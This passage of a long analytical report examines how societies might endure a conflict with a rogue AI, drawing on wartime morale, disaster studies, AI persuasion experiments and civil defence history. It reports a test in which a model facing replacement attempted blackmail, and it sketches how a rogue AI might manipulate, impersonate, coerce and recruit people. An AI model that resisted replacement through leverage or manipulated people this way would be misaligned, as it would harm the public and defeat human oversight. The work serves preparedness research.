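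People seem to have adapted to the raids much more readily when they saw a point in enduring them. Only about a third of German civilians said they had got used to the raids, compared with about 70% of the foreign workers whom Germany had brought in for forced labour. The investigators' explanation is that bombs meant defeat to the Germans and liberation to the labourers. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

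Germans gave these interviews to their conquerors weeks after losing, and many had reason to say they had given up on the regime long before. But letters captured during the war and the regime's own secret reports are just as gloomy.

### Hunger in Leningrad

German and Finnish forces cut off Leningrad, now St Petersburg, from September 1941 to January 1944. Estimates of civilian deaths range from about 600,000 to more than a million. Most of the dead starved in the first winter. For five weeks in late 1941, children, office workers and people without jobs received 125 grams of bread a day, some of it filler.

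Leningrad held out, but many residents could no longer help one another. Diaries describe some families who shared every crumb and others who stole from each other. Thieves killed for ration cards, and the police arrested about 2,000 people for cannibalism. Passers-by left strangers lying in the snow, often because they were too weak to lift them.

Bakeries, hospitals and the ration system never stopped entirely during the siege of Leningrad. Lorries brought food across frozen Lake Ladoga and took people out, which left more food for those who remained. In the spring of 1942, hundreds of thousands of residents cleared the streets of ice, filth and bodies, and passenger trams ran again in April.

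It is hard to say how much of this was due to willpower. The secret police arrested people for defeatist talk, and surrender offered no safety, since German troops had orders to refuse it. The siege suggests that a city can keep working after everyday ties between people have badly weakened, as long as someone can still deliver food. Below a certain ration, people are too weak to cooperate. Food mattered in Germany too, where the first talk of revolt in one series of secret reports came from workers who expected to go hungry in early 1945.

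### Four years of polls in Ukraine

For Ukraine, unlike Germany and Leningrad, there are surveys that repeatedly asked people the same question during the war. Since 2022 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked Ukrainians how much longer they are willing to endure the war. A little over 70% said as long as necessary in the first two years, but fewer than 60% did by the end of 2024.

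The share then rose back to 60% by early June 2025 (UNN, *Number of Ukrainians who are ready to endure the war*). It was 62% in September (Ukrinform, *62% of Ukrainians say they are prepared to endure war*) and 63% in December (Balachuk, 2025, *Most Ukrainians ready to endure war for as long as needed*). In late January 2026 it was 65%, even though Russian attacks on the energy system were causing power cuts at the time (Nynko, 2026, *Ukrainian resilience remains strong as war enters fifth year*).

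Ukrainians' endurance didn't depend on believing the war would end soon. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fewer Ukrainians now believe war will end in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the share who expected an end by mid-2026 fell from 33% in the autumn to 20% in January. By then, 43% expected the war to last into 2027 or later.

Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war then dropped sharply, to 54% in early March (Hrychyshkina and Balachuk, 2026, *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war*) and 48% in April. By the start of August it had recovered to 61% (Aris, 2026, *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*). Someone who saw only the polls from January to April might have concluded that Ukraine was about to give up.

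Some of the smaller changes, such as the rise from 62% to 65%, may be noise. KIIS's December poll used 547 telephone interviews, according to Ukrainian News' *Poll*, so chance alone can shift a result by about four points either way. The fall of 17 points and the rise of 13 are too large to dismiss as noise.

Trust in the president has been less steady than these figures might suggest. Novinite's *Most Ukrainians Willing to Endure War as Zelensky Retains Strong Support* (2025) reports that 61% of Ukrainians trusted Volodymyr Zelensky in December, but the figure had swung from 49% to 65% within weeks. A corruption scandal broke around that time, yet willingness to endure the war did not fall. Re: Russia's *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable* offers a likely reason. Nearly 70% of Ukrainians believe that Russia intends to commit genocide or destroy their state, which gives them reason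 to endure the war whatever they think of the president.

OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026) describes several serious limits of wartime polls. When KIIS asked people whether an acquaintance trusted Zelensky, instead of whether they did themselves, the share saying yes fell from 61% to 53%, so some respondents to the direct question were probably giving the answer they thought was expected. Pollsters also miss soldiers at the front, many of whom strongly favour fighting on, and people who live near it, who are probably wearier than most. These omissions bias the results in opposite directions. KIIS interviews only people in government-held territory, so it leaves out the millions who have gone abroad, much as investigators in bombed German cities missed the most demoralised residents, who had already left. Respondents can also say "as long as it takes" without having to do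 anything to back it up.

Ukraine has also received money and weapons from abroad, and it has regions far from the front where people can rest. In a worldwide conflict with a rogue AI, there might be no allies able to spare any help.

### Neighbours who already know each other

The political scientist Daniel Aldrich argues that social capital, the ties and trust that let people help each other and act together, predicts recovery from disasters better than money or the scale of the damage. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, fires spread through the neighbourhood of Mano. Residents formed bucket brigades and saved many houses. They had been organising since the 1960s, when they campaigned against factory pollution. In nearby Mikura, which had no such history, people watched their homes burn. Aldrich also compared Kobe's nine wards and found that population recovered faster where residents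 had founded more non-profit groups per head.

Aldrich and the economist Yasuyuki Sawada compared death rates from the 2011 tsunami in 133 towns, cities and villages in north-eastern Japan. The rates ranged from zero to about a tenth of residents. The height of the wave explained part of the difference, but places with more social capital also lost fewer people, plausibly because neighbours knew who would need help getting to higher ground.

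These are correlations, and close-knit places may differ in ways nobody measured. A tsunami also tests people for less than an hour. Aldrich has also described how, after the 2004 tsunami in southern India, tightly organised fishing villages obtained aid quickly for their own members, while Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system) and widows often went without.

People who suffered more violence in war tend to be slightly more cooperative. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the original data from 16 studies that compared people who had suffered more and less violence during wars in countries including Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi and Nepal. The more exposed people scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on an overall index of cooperation, about enough to move a person from the middle of the ranking to the 53rd percentile. In Sierra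 Leone, families that had experienced violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to say they attended community meetings.

The effect was larger in experiments, many of which gave people real money to keep or share. It was about 0.25 standard deviations towards members of their own group, such as people from the same village, which is enough to move an average person to the 60th percentile. It was only 0.04 towards outsiders, which could easily be chance, though that estimate comes from just four sets of results. In a study of young street footballers in Sierra Leone, those who had lived through more violence were more generous to their teammates but no more generous to their opponents, and they also received more yellow and red cards.

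In Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought each other in the civil war of the 1990s, exposure to violence was associated with lower trust within villages. The drop was largest where the opposing sides lived side by side. This case may be the most relevant if a rogue AI recruits human helpers, because people who suspected a neighbour of working for it might behave more like Tajik villagers than Sierra Leonean ones.

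Nearly all of these studies show how people behave after the fighting has stopped. An exception is an experiment with 50 older Israelis before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. During the war, they became more willing to punish people who wouldn't cooperate and to reward those who did. Bauer and colleagues also warn that comparing victims with non-victims can't show whether a war made the whole society more or less cooperative.

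### A town with someone to blame

The strongest evidence against lasting solidarity comes from disasters that people caused. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled at least 11 million gallons of oil. Cordova, a fishing town of about 2,400 people, depended on those waters. Sociologists surveyed the town eight times between 1989 and 2006, in one of the longest studies of any disaster.

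Researchers studying a town hit by the Exxon Valdez oil spill found a corrosive community, their term for one divided by blame and distrust after a disaster that people caused. Residents could not agree on how much harm the oil had done or who was responsible for it. Those who had taken well-paid clean-up work fell out with those who had not. *Long-Term Community Impacts of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Picou and Martin, 2007) reports that in 2006, 64% of the residents who gave an opinion still thought the town was more fragmented than before the spill. About 40% had no trust at all in the federal government.

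The lack of a clear ending seems to be part of the problem. In *A Human Disaster* (Yeoman, 2010), a researcher from the Cordova study says that people usually stop blaming God for a natural disaster within a week, but that after a disaster with a responsible party "there's never an 'all-clear'".

The lawsuits made things worse. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay about $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon appealed for 14 years, until the Supreme Court cut the sum to about $500 million. Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004), in *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community*, concluded that being a party to the case and the stress of it were prominent sources of distress three and a half years after the spill. Researchers also tracked unwanted thoughts about the spill on a scale from 0 to 35. People who were suing averaged 12.5 in 1991 and 14.7 in 2000, while others averaged 7.1 and 6.9. Having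 a job in fishing also predicted stress in 1992 but not in 2000, even though the fishery had not recovered.

The lawsuits may not have caused all of this, because the people who had lost the most were probably the most likely both to sue and to stay upset. According to a chapter from United Nations University Press, Cordova was already "a conflict-ridden town" before the spill, and it may look worse than its neighbours because researchers collected more data there. The town had not fallen apart either. In 2006, 94% of residents called it a good place to raise children, and most still had great trust in their friends and relatives.

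### An enemy abroad and culprits at home

In a conflict with a rogue AI, as in Ukraine, people would face an attacker that few of them had any reason to side with. As in Cordova, they could also blame the company that built it, the investors who profited from it and the officials who let it operate. After OpenAI's agents broke into other firms' servers in July 2026, specialists argued over who was at fault, even though nobody had died. Much of the anger in a real conflict would be deserved, and a government that tried to suppress it in the name of unity would probably add to it.

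An outside enemy does not guarantee unity. Germans under enemy bombing still turned on the leaders who had begun the war, whereas Ukrainians did not start theirs. People in a country with a leading AI company would be closer to the German position, because their own side would have made the AI attacking them. People elsewhere might unite more easily, but against that country as well as the AI.

Fairness is one of the few conditions that a government can control from the first week. If officials have to cut off power or networks to contain an AI, some districts will lose more than others. People in Krefeld noticed such differences even in who was getting bombed. A published rota that applied the same rules to ministers and AI executives as to everyone else would give residents less reason to suspect that someone had bought an exemption, though the cuts would still cause hardship.

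People need to see that officials are competent, but promises that prove false can undermine their confidence. In the last winter of the Second World War, German newspapers told readers that the days of air terror were numbered, which made the next raid more depressing. Officials who announced that they had eradicated a rogue AI would take the same risk, because they might have missed a copy. The Ukrainian polls suggest that people can accept a long war when they are told honestly that it will be long, or at least when they can work that out for themselves. They seem to need a believable chance of coming through it, even if the end is years away.

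Compensation could matter as much as any of these. Picou and colleagues recommend finding alternatives to litigation. The state could pay victims quickly and then seek the money from the AI developer, which would keep thousands of families out of court while still holding the company responsible. This would be harder if the company had gone bankrupt, or if the government needed the company's engineers to fight the AI.

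Whether a society held together would probably depend most on the type of conflict. If AI copies stole and sabotaged for years without causing an obvious catastrophe, people would face most of the conditions that divided Cordova, including the lack of an all-clear. An AI that openly attacked cities would kill far more people, but the survivors might find it easier to stay united as long as they had enough to eat.

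## What changes when the adversary can talk to everyone?

Most research on how people behave in disasters is about dangers like floods, which can't lie to people about what is happening or pay them to make it worse. Wartime enemies do communicate with the public, but with leaflets and radio they had to say much the same thing to everyone. A rogue AI could hold a separate conversation with each person, in the voice of someone that person trusts.

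People help strangers in an emergency partly because they can see that they share a danger. An AI could hide that, for instance by telling one town that ministers had cut its power to protect the rich. It could also deny attacking anyone. Even in a town as divided as Cordova, everyone knew which ship had spilled the oil. After Spain's 2025 blackout, many people wrongly suspected an attack. A rogue AI would benefit if people made the opposite mistake and took real attacks for accidents or blamed them on their own government.

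### How persuasive is AI?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

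In these experiments, giving the model personal details about each person added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, though many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting such details. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Neither study gave the AI anything like a person's private email, so they don't rule out subtler or nastier kinds of tailoring.

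Rogue AI copies too weak to win a conflict might still be very persuasive, because arguing well does not require a huge data centre. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to pick a small open model's most persuasive reply at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

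Choices between candidates are harder to shift. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the 2,306 American participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, still more than a typical political advert achieves. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, on which few people had firm views. A conflict with AI would raise many unfamiliar questions on which people had no settled opinion.

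AI is now more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, who had researched the issues beforehand and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. It moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

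Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and made it write short messages, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. An AI posing as someone's cousin would have to text at a person's usual length and speed, so it would lose much of this advantage, although it would gain the trust people place in a cousin.

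Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with 3,996 Americans, that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. People the AI misled rated it as more informative than people it corrected did. One leading model almost always refused to promote conspiracies, but a rogue AI would have no such restraint.

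People may also lower their guard because they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote every reply but some participants believed they were chatting with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They thought a machine's opinion was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it.

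### From the laboratory to a conflict

These effects fade. A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An adversary in a long conflict could repeat itself, but nobody has shown that repetition would keep shifting opinions.

Changing what people do is different from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on actions. In the charity test by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people to give away an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. Sabotaging a substation is a far more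 serious act than signing a petition or giving away pennies.

The strongest reason to doubt that AI could persuade people on a large scale comes from a study of everyday chatbot use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. For four in ten of those assigned to the quiet persuasion, the subject never came up. Users of the persuading chatbot were also more likely to find it biased and less keen to keep using it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more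 broadly that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them.

That is reassuring about peacetime, but a conflict would give an AI openings that this chatbot lacked. During a blackout, people would ask their assistants why the power was off and whom to believe. A rogue AI that controlled those assistants would have a willing audience several times a day. But people would also have far more reason to be suspicious than they do when a chatbot discusses basic income.

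None of these experiments tested an AI known to be attacking the people it talked to, but research on war propaganda gives some guidance. The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz concluded in 1948, largely from interviews with prisoners, that Allied appeals had little effect on German soldiers as long as their small units held together. Appeals worked better on men who had lost contact with their comrades. Later historians thought that Shils and Janowitz underrated the soldiers' belief in Nazism.

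In 1994, the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill Tutsis. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that received the signal with villages where hills blocked it, and attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. Other researchers dispute the estimate. The station also had the backing of the government and armed militias, which a rogue AI might lack.

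Average effects can also be the wrong measure. Suppose an AI contacts 50 million people and persuades one in 100,000 to help it. Opinion polls would not detect the change, but the AI would have 500 helpers. It also would not have to rely on argument. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most of the experiments tested arguments, but a rogue AI could add forged evidence, threats and money.

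### Would people give up their AI?

Containing a rogue AI might require governments to switch off assistants and companions that millions of people use. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. Among users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on it for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Slashdot, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in several countries, in which 33% said they had an AI companion. But 93% also had at least one strong friendship in person.

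Most people could probably manage without an assistant for a while. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid regular ChatGPT users $40 a week to stop using AI. Of those asked to stop for two weeks who finished the study, 81% complied fully, or about 70% if dropouts are included. They became slightly less lonely than the comparison group and spent time with more people, partly because they asked friends and colleagues for the help they would have sought from AI. Their working hours did not change measurably.

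The study recruited only people willing to stop using AI for the payment offered, and most of them used it for work rather than company. They also knew when they would get access back. Still, the study suggests that an emergency shutdown could bring neighbours into contact when they needed each other.

A small minority would resist a model's removal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested within hours under the slogan #Keep4o, and the company restored the old model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13% described relying on it for work. Lai concluded that taking away people's choice helped turn private grief into collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how many users felt this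 way, but the episode shows that a small, vocal group can get a company to reverse its decision to retire a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

Some users become upset when they lose an AI companion, and some try to bring it back. After Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion chatbots in 2023, angry, sad and fearful posts on Reddit stayed above their usual level for close to a month, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. *After the lights go out* describes users who moved to another service or tried to recreate the relationship there. If the companion were a rogue AI, some users might hide a copy of it on their own computers.

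Researchers disagree about how deep these bonds are. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that did not find good evidence of true attachment or addiction. GPT-4o had also not hurt the people who defended it. Many users might drop a companion at once if they believed it was cutting off hospitals, but the companion could deny it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who had ended the relationship themselves felt more closure, so a government with a few days to spare might do better to ask users to say goodbye than to cut them off without notice.

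### Why people help an enemy

People who helped occupying armies rarely had one clear motive, and many cooperated in some ways while resisting in others. Their motives were coercion, gain, belief and despair, and a rogue AI could use each of these.

Coercion depends on control. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas found that during the Greek civil war of the 1940s, civilians mostly cooperated with whichever side controlled their village, whatever they had thought of it before. A rogue AI would not control villages, but it might coerce people through its control of a hospital's records or a person's private messages. In 2025 Anthropic tested how models behaved when they faced replacement and had found evidence of an executive's affair. Its own Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The scenario was fictional, and the researchers had left the model few other ways to avoid replacement.

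People also collaborate for money. French building firms made good money from Germany's coastal fortifications in the Second World War. Today an employer can hire people without meeting them. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that was holding aid and equipment for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had made contact with Russia's Wagner group through Telegram. An AI with stolen money could recruit in the same way, and its recruits might think they were working for an ordinary criminal.

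Committed believers are usually few. Norway's Nazi party had about 43,000 members at its wartime peak, in a country of three million. But trusted leaders can make collaboration respectable. Philippe Pétain, who later led Vichy France, commanded French troops at Verdun in 1916. Using a French intelligence file on more than 95,000 collaborators, the economist Julia Cagé and colleagues found that places whose regiments had happened to serve under him there produced about 7% more collaborators a generation later than other places did. An AI might therefore gain more from winning over one popular general or preacher than from sending a million clever messages.

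Despair may be the easiest motive to exploit. After the defeat of 1940, many French people thought Germany had already won the war and that they should come to terms with it. A rogue AI would have good reason to claim that it had already won too, however strong it really was. It could even quote the researchers who argue that nobody could beat a superintelligence. Officials would need believable evidence that people could hold out, such as districts where the power had come back.

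Governments could reduce some of these motives more easily than others. Someone being blackmailed by an AI is more likely to come forward if the law promises leniency for early confession. Emergency payments would make the AI's money less tempting. Harsh punishment for small acts of help might backfire, because someone who has already run one errand for the AI would have nothing to gain by stopping.

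### Proving who is speaking

In the summer of 1940, BBC newsreaders began to give their names on air so that listeners would learn their voices and could recognise a German impostor. A familiar voice no longer protects listeners in this way, because AI can clone it. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington and colleagues, people judged an AI clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. Video can be faked too. In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes.

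Checking who sent a message is more reliable than judging whether a voice sounds real. With a digital signature, an agency uses a secret key to sign each message, and anyone's phone can use a matching public key to confirm that the message was signed with the agency's key and hasn't been altered. This protects against forgery but not against a stolen key or a mistaken official. In January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming missile through the genuine alert system, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Agencies would need a second team, with separate equipment, that could cancel a false alert within minutes.

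Broadcast radio also has the advantage that everyone in range hears the same words, so an AI can't tell each household something different, and neighbours can compare what they heard. A false broadcast is also public, which gives the real speaker a chance to deny it. In March 2022 hackers used a television station's website to post a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Ukrainian officials had warned about two weeks earlier to expect such a fake, and Zelensky quickly answered with a video of his own. The fake was clumsy, so this was not a hard test of whether warnings and denials work.

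Sweden went a step further in 2018, when its government sent every household a booklet on war and crisis that told readers in advance to treat any report that resistance was to end as false. A government could make similar standing promises about AI, such as that no official will ever phone to ask someone to reconnect a machine. Such promises have to be few and simple, because an adversary would exploit the first one the government broke.

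Families and workplaces can set up their own ways to check a caller's identity. In December 2024, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word. Firms can require staff to call back on a known number and get a second person's approval before paying money or changing a system. These checks cost almost nothing and would probably have saved Arup its money. But a secret word is no longer secret once someone says it near a compromised phone, and there seem to be no published trials of how often people remember to use one when they hear what sounds like their child crying for help.

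Face-to-face contact is the hardest channel for an AI without robots to fake. It can also change minds for longer than most messages do. In a 2016 experiment in Miami, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The experiment showed that these conversations can persuade people, not that they help people resist persuasion, but street meetings could use the same strength to pass on instructions and settle rumours. Such meetings also fit what Shils and Janowitz found about small units. However, a human helping the AI could attend them too.

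### Warning people in advance

Psychologists use "prebunking" to mean warning people about manipulation before they meet it. The best evidence on whether this works against AI comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Orchinik and Rand told some participants that AI models can be set up to persuade and may present only one side, then had everyone talk with a model that was trying to change their views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the short warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48%. Telling participants which way the AI would argue made no clear difference.

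Half is a large reduction for a few sentences of text, but participants read the warning just before the conversation. Warnings in daily life have less effect. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos about manipulation techniques as adverts on YouTube, and viewers tested within a day were about 5% better at recognising the techniques. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2025 that the benefit of such texts and videos could last about a month, and that reminders extended it. In a conflict that lasted years, agencies would have to keep repeating the lesson.

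Correction afterwards also helps. Costello and colleagues had their AI correct the false beliefs it had spread, and this reversed them. In a conflict, someone would first have to find out what the AI had told each person in private, so a public place to report suspicious conversations would be useful.

Both sides can also use warnings to make the other less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that people who thought ChatGPT was biased were less persuaded when it tried to correct economic misconceptions in conversation, even though it was arguing for what most economists believe. A rogue AI could make honest officials less persuasive in the same way by telling people, perhaps with real examples, that governments lie in wartime.

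### The price of suspicion

A society that distrusted every message would be safe from fake ones but unable to organise anything. Suppose people receive 100 emergency messages, of which 5 are fake, and a campaign of warnings makes them ignore 80% of the fakes but also 20% of the genuine messages. They would avoid 4 fakes and miss 19 genuine messages. The campaign might still be worthwhile if each fake could kill people and the genuine messages were routine, but it would be a disaster if the genuine messages were about which water was safe to drink.

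The numbers are invented, but experiments have found the side effect. In a 2024 study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes and colleagues found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. A 2023 reanalysis by Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham found that games meant to teach people to spot fake news mostly made them more likely to call any story false. The warning used by Orchinik and Rand did better, causing no significant drop in trust in AI generally, but they did not test whether people also resisted good advice. Signatures and call-back rules avoid much of the problem because they help people accept genuine messages as well as reject fakes.

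Politicians can exploit suspicion too. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could win back some support after a scandal by calling a true written report misinformation. This did not work when there was video, but it might once convincing fake video is common.

Sweden created its Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022 to identify and counter disinformation from abroad and train other public bodies to do the same. One of its early tasks was countering a campaign that falsely accused Swedish social services of kidnapping Muslim children. Nobody can say how well the agency works, because nobody can know what Swedes would have believed without it. The agency deals only with foreign influence, a limit meant to keep it out of domestic debate. A rogue AI might have been built in the country it targets and might speak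 through local people, so a government would be tempted to widen such an agency's remit to cover its own citizens.

Britain's experience suggests why that would be risky. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published documents showing that government units set up to fight disinformation had recorded criticism of pandemic policy by journalists, academics and members of parliament. The government replied that it was tracking themes, not individuals. In a conflict with AI, some critics would be victims or agents of the AI, and officials could dismiss almost any critic as one.

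It would be safer to give an agency a narrower job. It could confirm whether an official message was genuine and publish evidence that an AI controlled certain accounts, but it would not police opinions. Courts and opposition politicians could check its evidence. A rogue AI would also tell people some things that were true, because an accurate report that ministers had hidden a failure could do more harm than a lie. A person who repeated such a report would not be a collaborator.

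## What has civil defence achieved, and where did it fail?

Civil defence has saved lives when it gave people simple protection against a danger they understood. It has done badly when officials gave little thought to how people would live during the emergency, or when the public stopped believing the plans could work. Britain in the Second World War and Ukraine since 2022 have used civil defence under attack. The United States, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland spent the Cold War preparing for attacks that never came, so the evidence about their programmes is much weaker. All six countries prepared mainly for bombs, fallout or invasion, and a rogue AI might use none of these.

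### Britain prepares for the bomber

British officials began planning for air raids in 1924 but did little for more than a decade. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, then a member of the cabinet, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". The 1938 crisis over Czechoslovakia showed how weak the defences were. According to The National Archives' *Civil defence measures*, spending on air raid precautions rose from £9.5 million in 1937–38 to £51 million in 1939–40, or about £1 per person.

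The best-known result was the Anderson shelter, a hut of corrugated steel that a family half-buried in its garden. *Civil Defence* (Thomas, 2016), a history of the buildings, reports that the British government had issued 2,300,878 of them by September 1940, many free to poorer households. Each held four to six people, enough for roughly 9 to 14 million in total. The scientist J. B. S. Haldane had argued in 1938 that Britain could afford bombproof shelters for everyone, but official schemes emphasised dispersal and self-reliance. Most employers ignored advice to build shelters for their workers, mainly because of the cost, until a 1939 law required them to act.

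Local councils ran the system, and volunteers did most of the work. The RAF Museum's *Air Raid Shelter Protection* puts the number of air raid wardens at about 1.4 million, almost all of them unpaid part-timers with day jobs. They enforced the blackout, looked after public shelters and helped put out small fires. They also kept track of who slept where, so rescuers knew where to dig. By Thomas's count, 2,739 civil defence workers died on duty.

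Some of the effort went into the wrong threat. Officials handed out about 38 million gas masks, but no one dropped gas on Britain. The masks may have helped deter a gas attack, though there is no way to tell. Ministers faced the same uncertainty in November 1939, when Britain had not yet suffered any heavy raids and newspapers were calling civil defence unnecessary. The air secretary told the War Cabinet that the precautions might be one reason there had been no heavy raids.

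### Londoners choose their own shelters

The British government had intended public shelters for short stays during raids and had ruled out using London Underground stations. When German bombers switched to night attacks in the autumn of 1940, Londoners took their bedding down to the platforms anyway. Officials gave way, then installed bunks for 22,000 people and opened 124 canteens.

Even so, only a small minority of Londoners sheltered on the platforms. Spartacus Educational's *Morrison Shelters* describes a census from November 1940, in which 27% of the Londoners questioned used Anderson shelters, 9% slept in public shelters and 4% in Underground stations. The other 60% were on duty or in their own homes. Wartime counts are rough, however. A newspaper report in Papers Past's *Airraid Shelters* gives 470,200 users of public shelters for the same month but only 214,000 users of domestic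 ones, which is hard to reconcile with the census.

Many families in industrial districts had no garden for an Anderson shelter. From March 1941 they could get a Morrison shelter, a steel cage that stood in the living room and doubled as a table. Investigators who examined 44 badly damaged houses found that, of the 136 people who had been inside Morrison shelters, 3 died and 13 were seriously injured. That suggests the cages worked well, although nobody knows how many people would have survived without them.

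There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many lives British shelters saved, but they would have saved more if people had used them more. The historian Richard Overy, in an article reprinted in *The Blitz*, argues that people died needlessly because they defied the raids, an attitude Britons still admire. Shelters could also be dangerous. In March 1943, 173 people died in a crush on the stairs to the shelter at Bethnal Green station, although no bomb had fallen there. The regional authorities had refused the local council's request for money to make the entrance safer.

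### The evacuees who went home

Evacuation was much less successful. *Child Evacuees in the Second World War* (2019), by government historians, reports that the government began moving more than 1.5 million people out of the cities in September 1939. The scheme was voluntary, and only 37% of those eligible in London left, according to *Proportion of total evacuable population of mothers and children actually evacuated*, an appendix to the official history.

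Most evacuees soon went home. When a member of Parliament asked for figures in January 1940, the health minister thought it "undesirable" to read them out and had them printed in the official record instead. According to that record, Hansard (1940), the following had returned by 8 January:

- 43% of the 734,883 children who had travelled without their mothers
- 86% of the 260,276 children who had travelled with their mothers
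- 88% of the 166,206 mothers

By one count, 59% of Britain's evacuees returned home. The government historians use higher figures, about 900,000 out of 1.5 million, but the share is almost the same. The heavy bombing of London did not begin until September 1940, so most evacuees had gone home months before the bombing they were evacuated to avoid.

Planners had worked out how to move people by train but had thought much less about how the receiving areas would look after them. *Evacuation and the Social Services*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history, describes rural councils that suddenly had to arrange communal meals and hostels with only a part-time clerk, a typist and "an office boy or two". The cities sent few of their doctors, midwives and school nurses with the children, because these staff were waiting at first aid posts for casualties. In London, about 440 school nurses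 were standing by.

Evacuated families who went home found schools closed or turned into civil defence posts. By the end of December 1939, more than a million children in the evacuation areas had gone without schooling for months. Officials hesitated to reopen the schools because that might encourage more families to return. The preparations had done serious harm before any heavy bombing took place. A government that expected an AI attack could repeat this mistake if it pulled nurses and engineers out of ordinary services to wait for a disaster that came late or took another form.

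Evacuation was of some use during the Blitz, when the danger was obvious and another 1.25 million people left the cities. But it worked poorly as a precaution that people had to keep up for months without seeing a reason for it.

### The United States prepares for nuclear war

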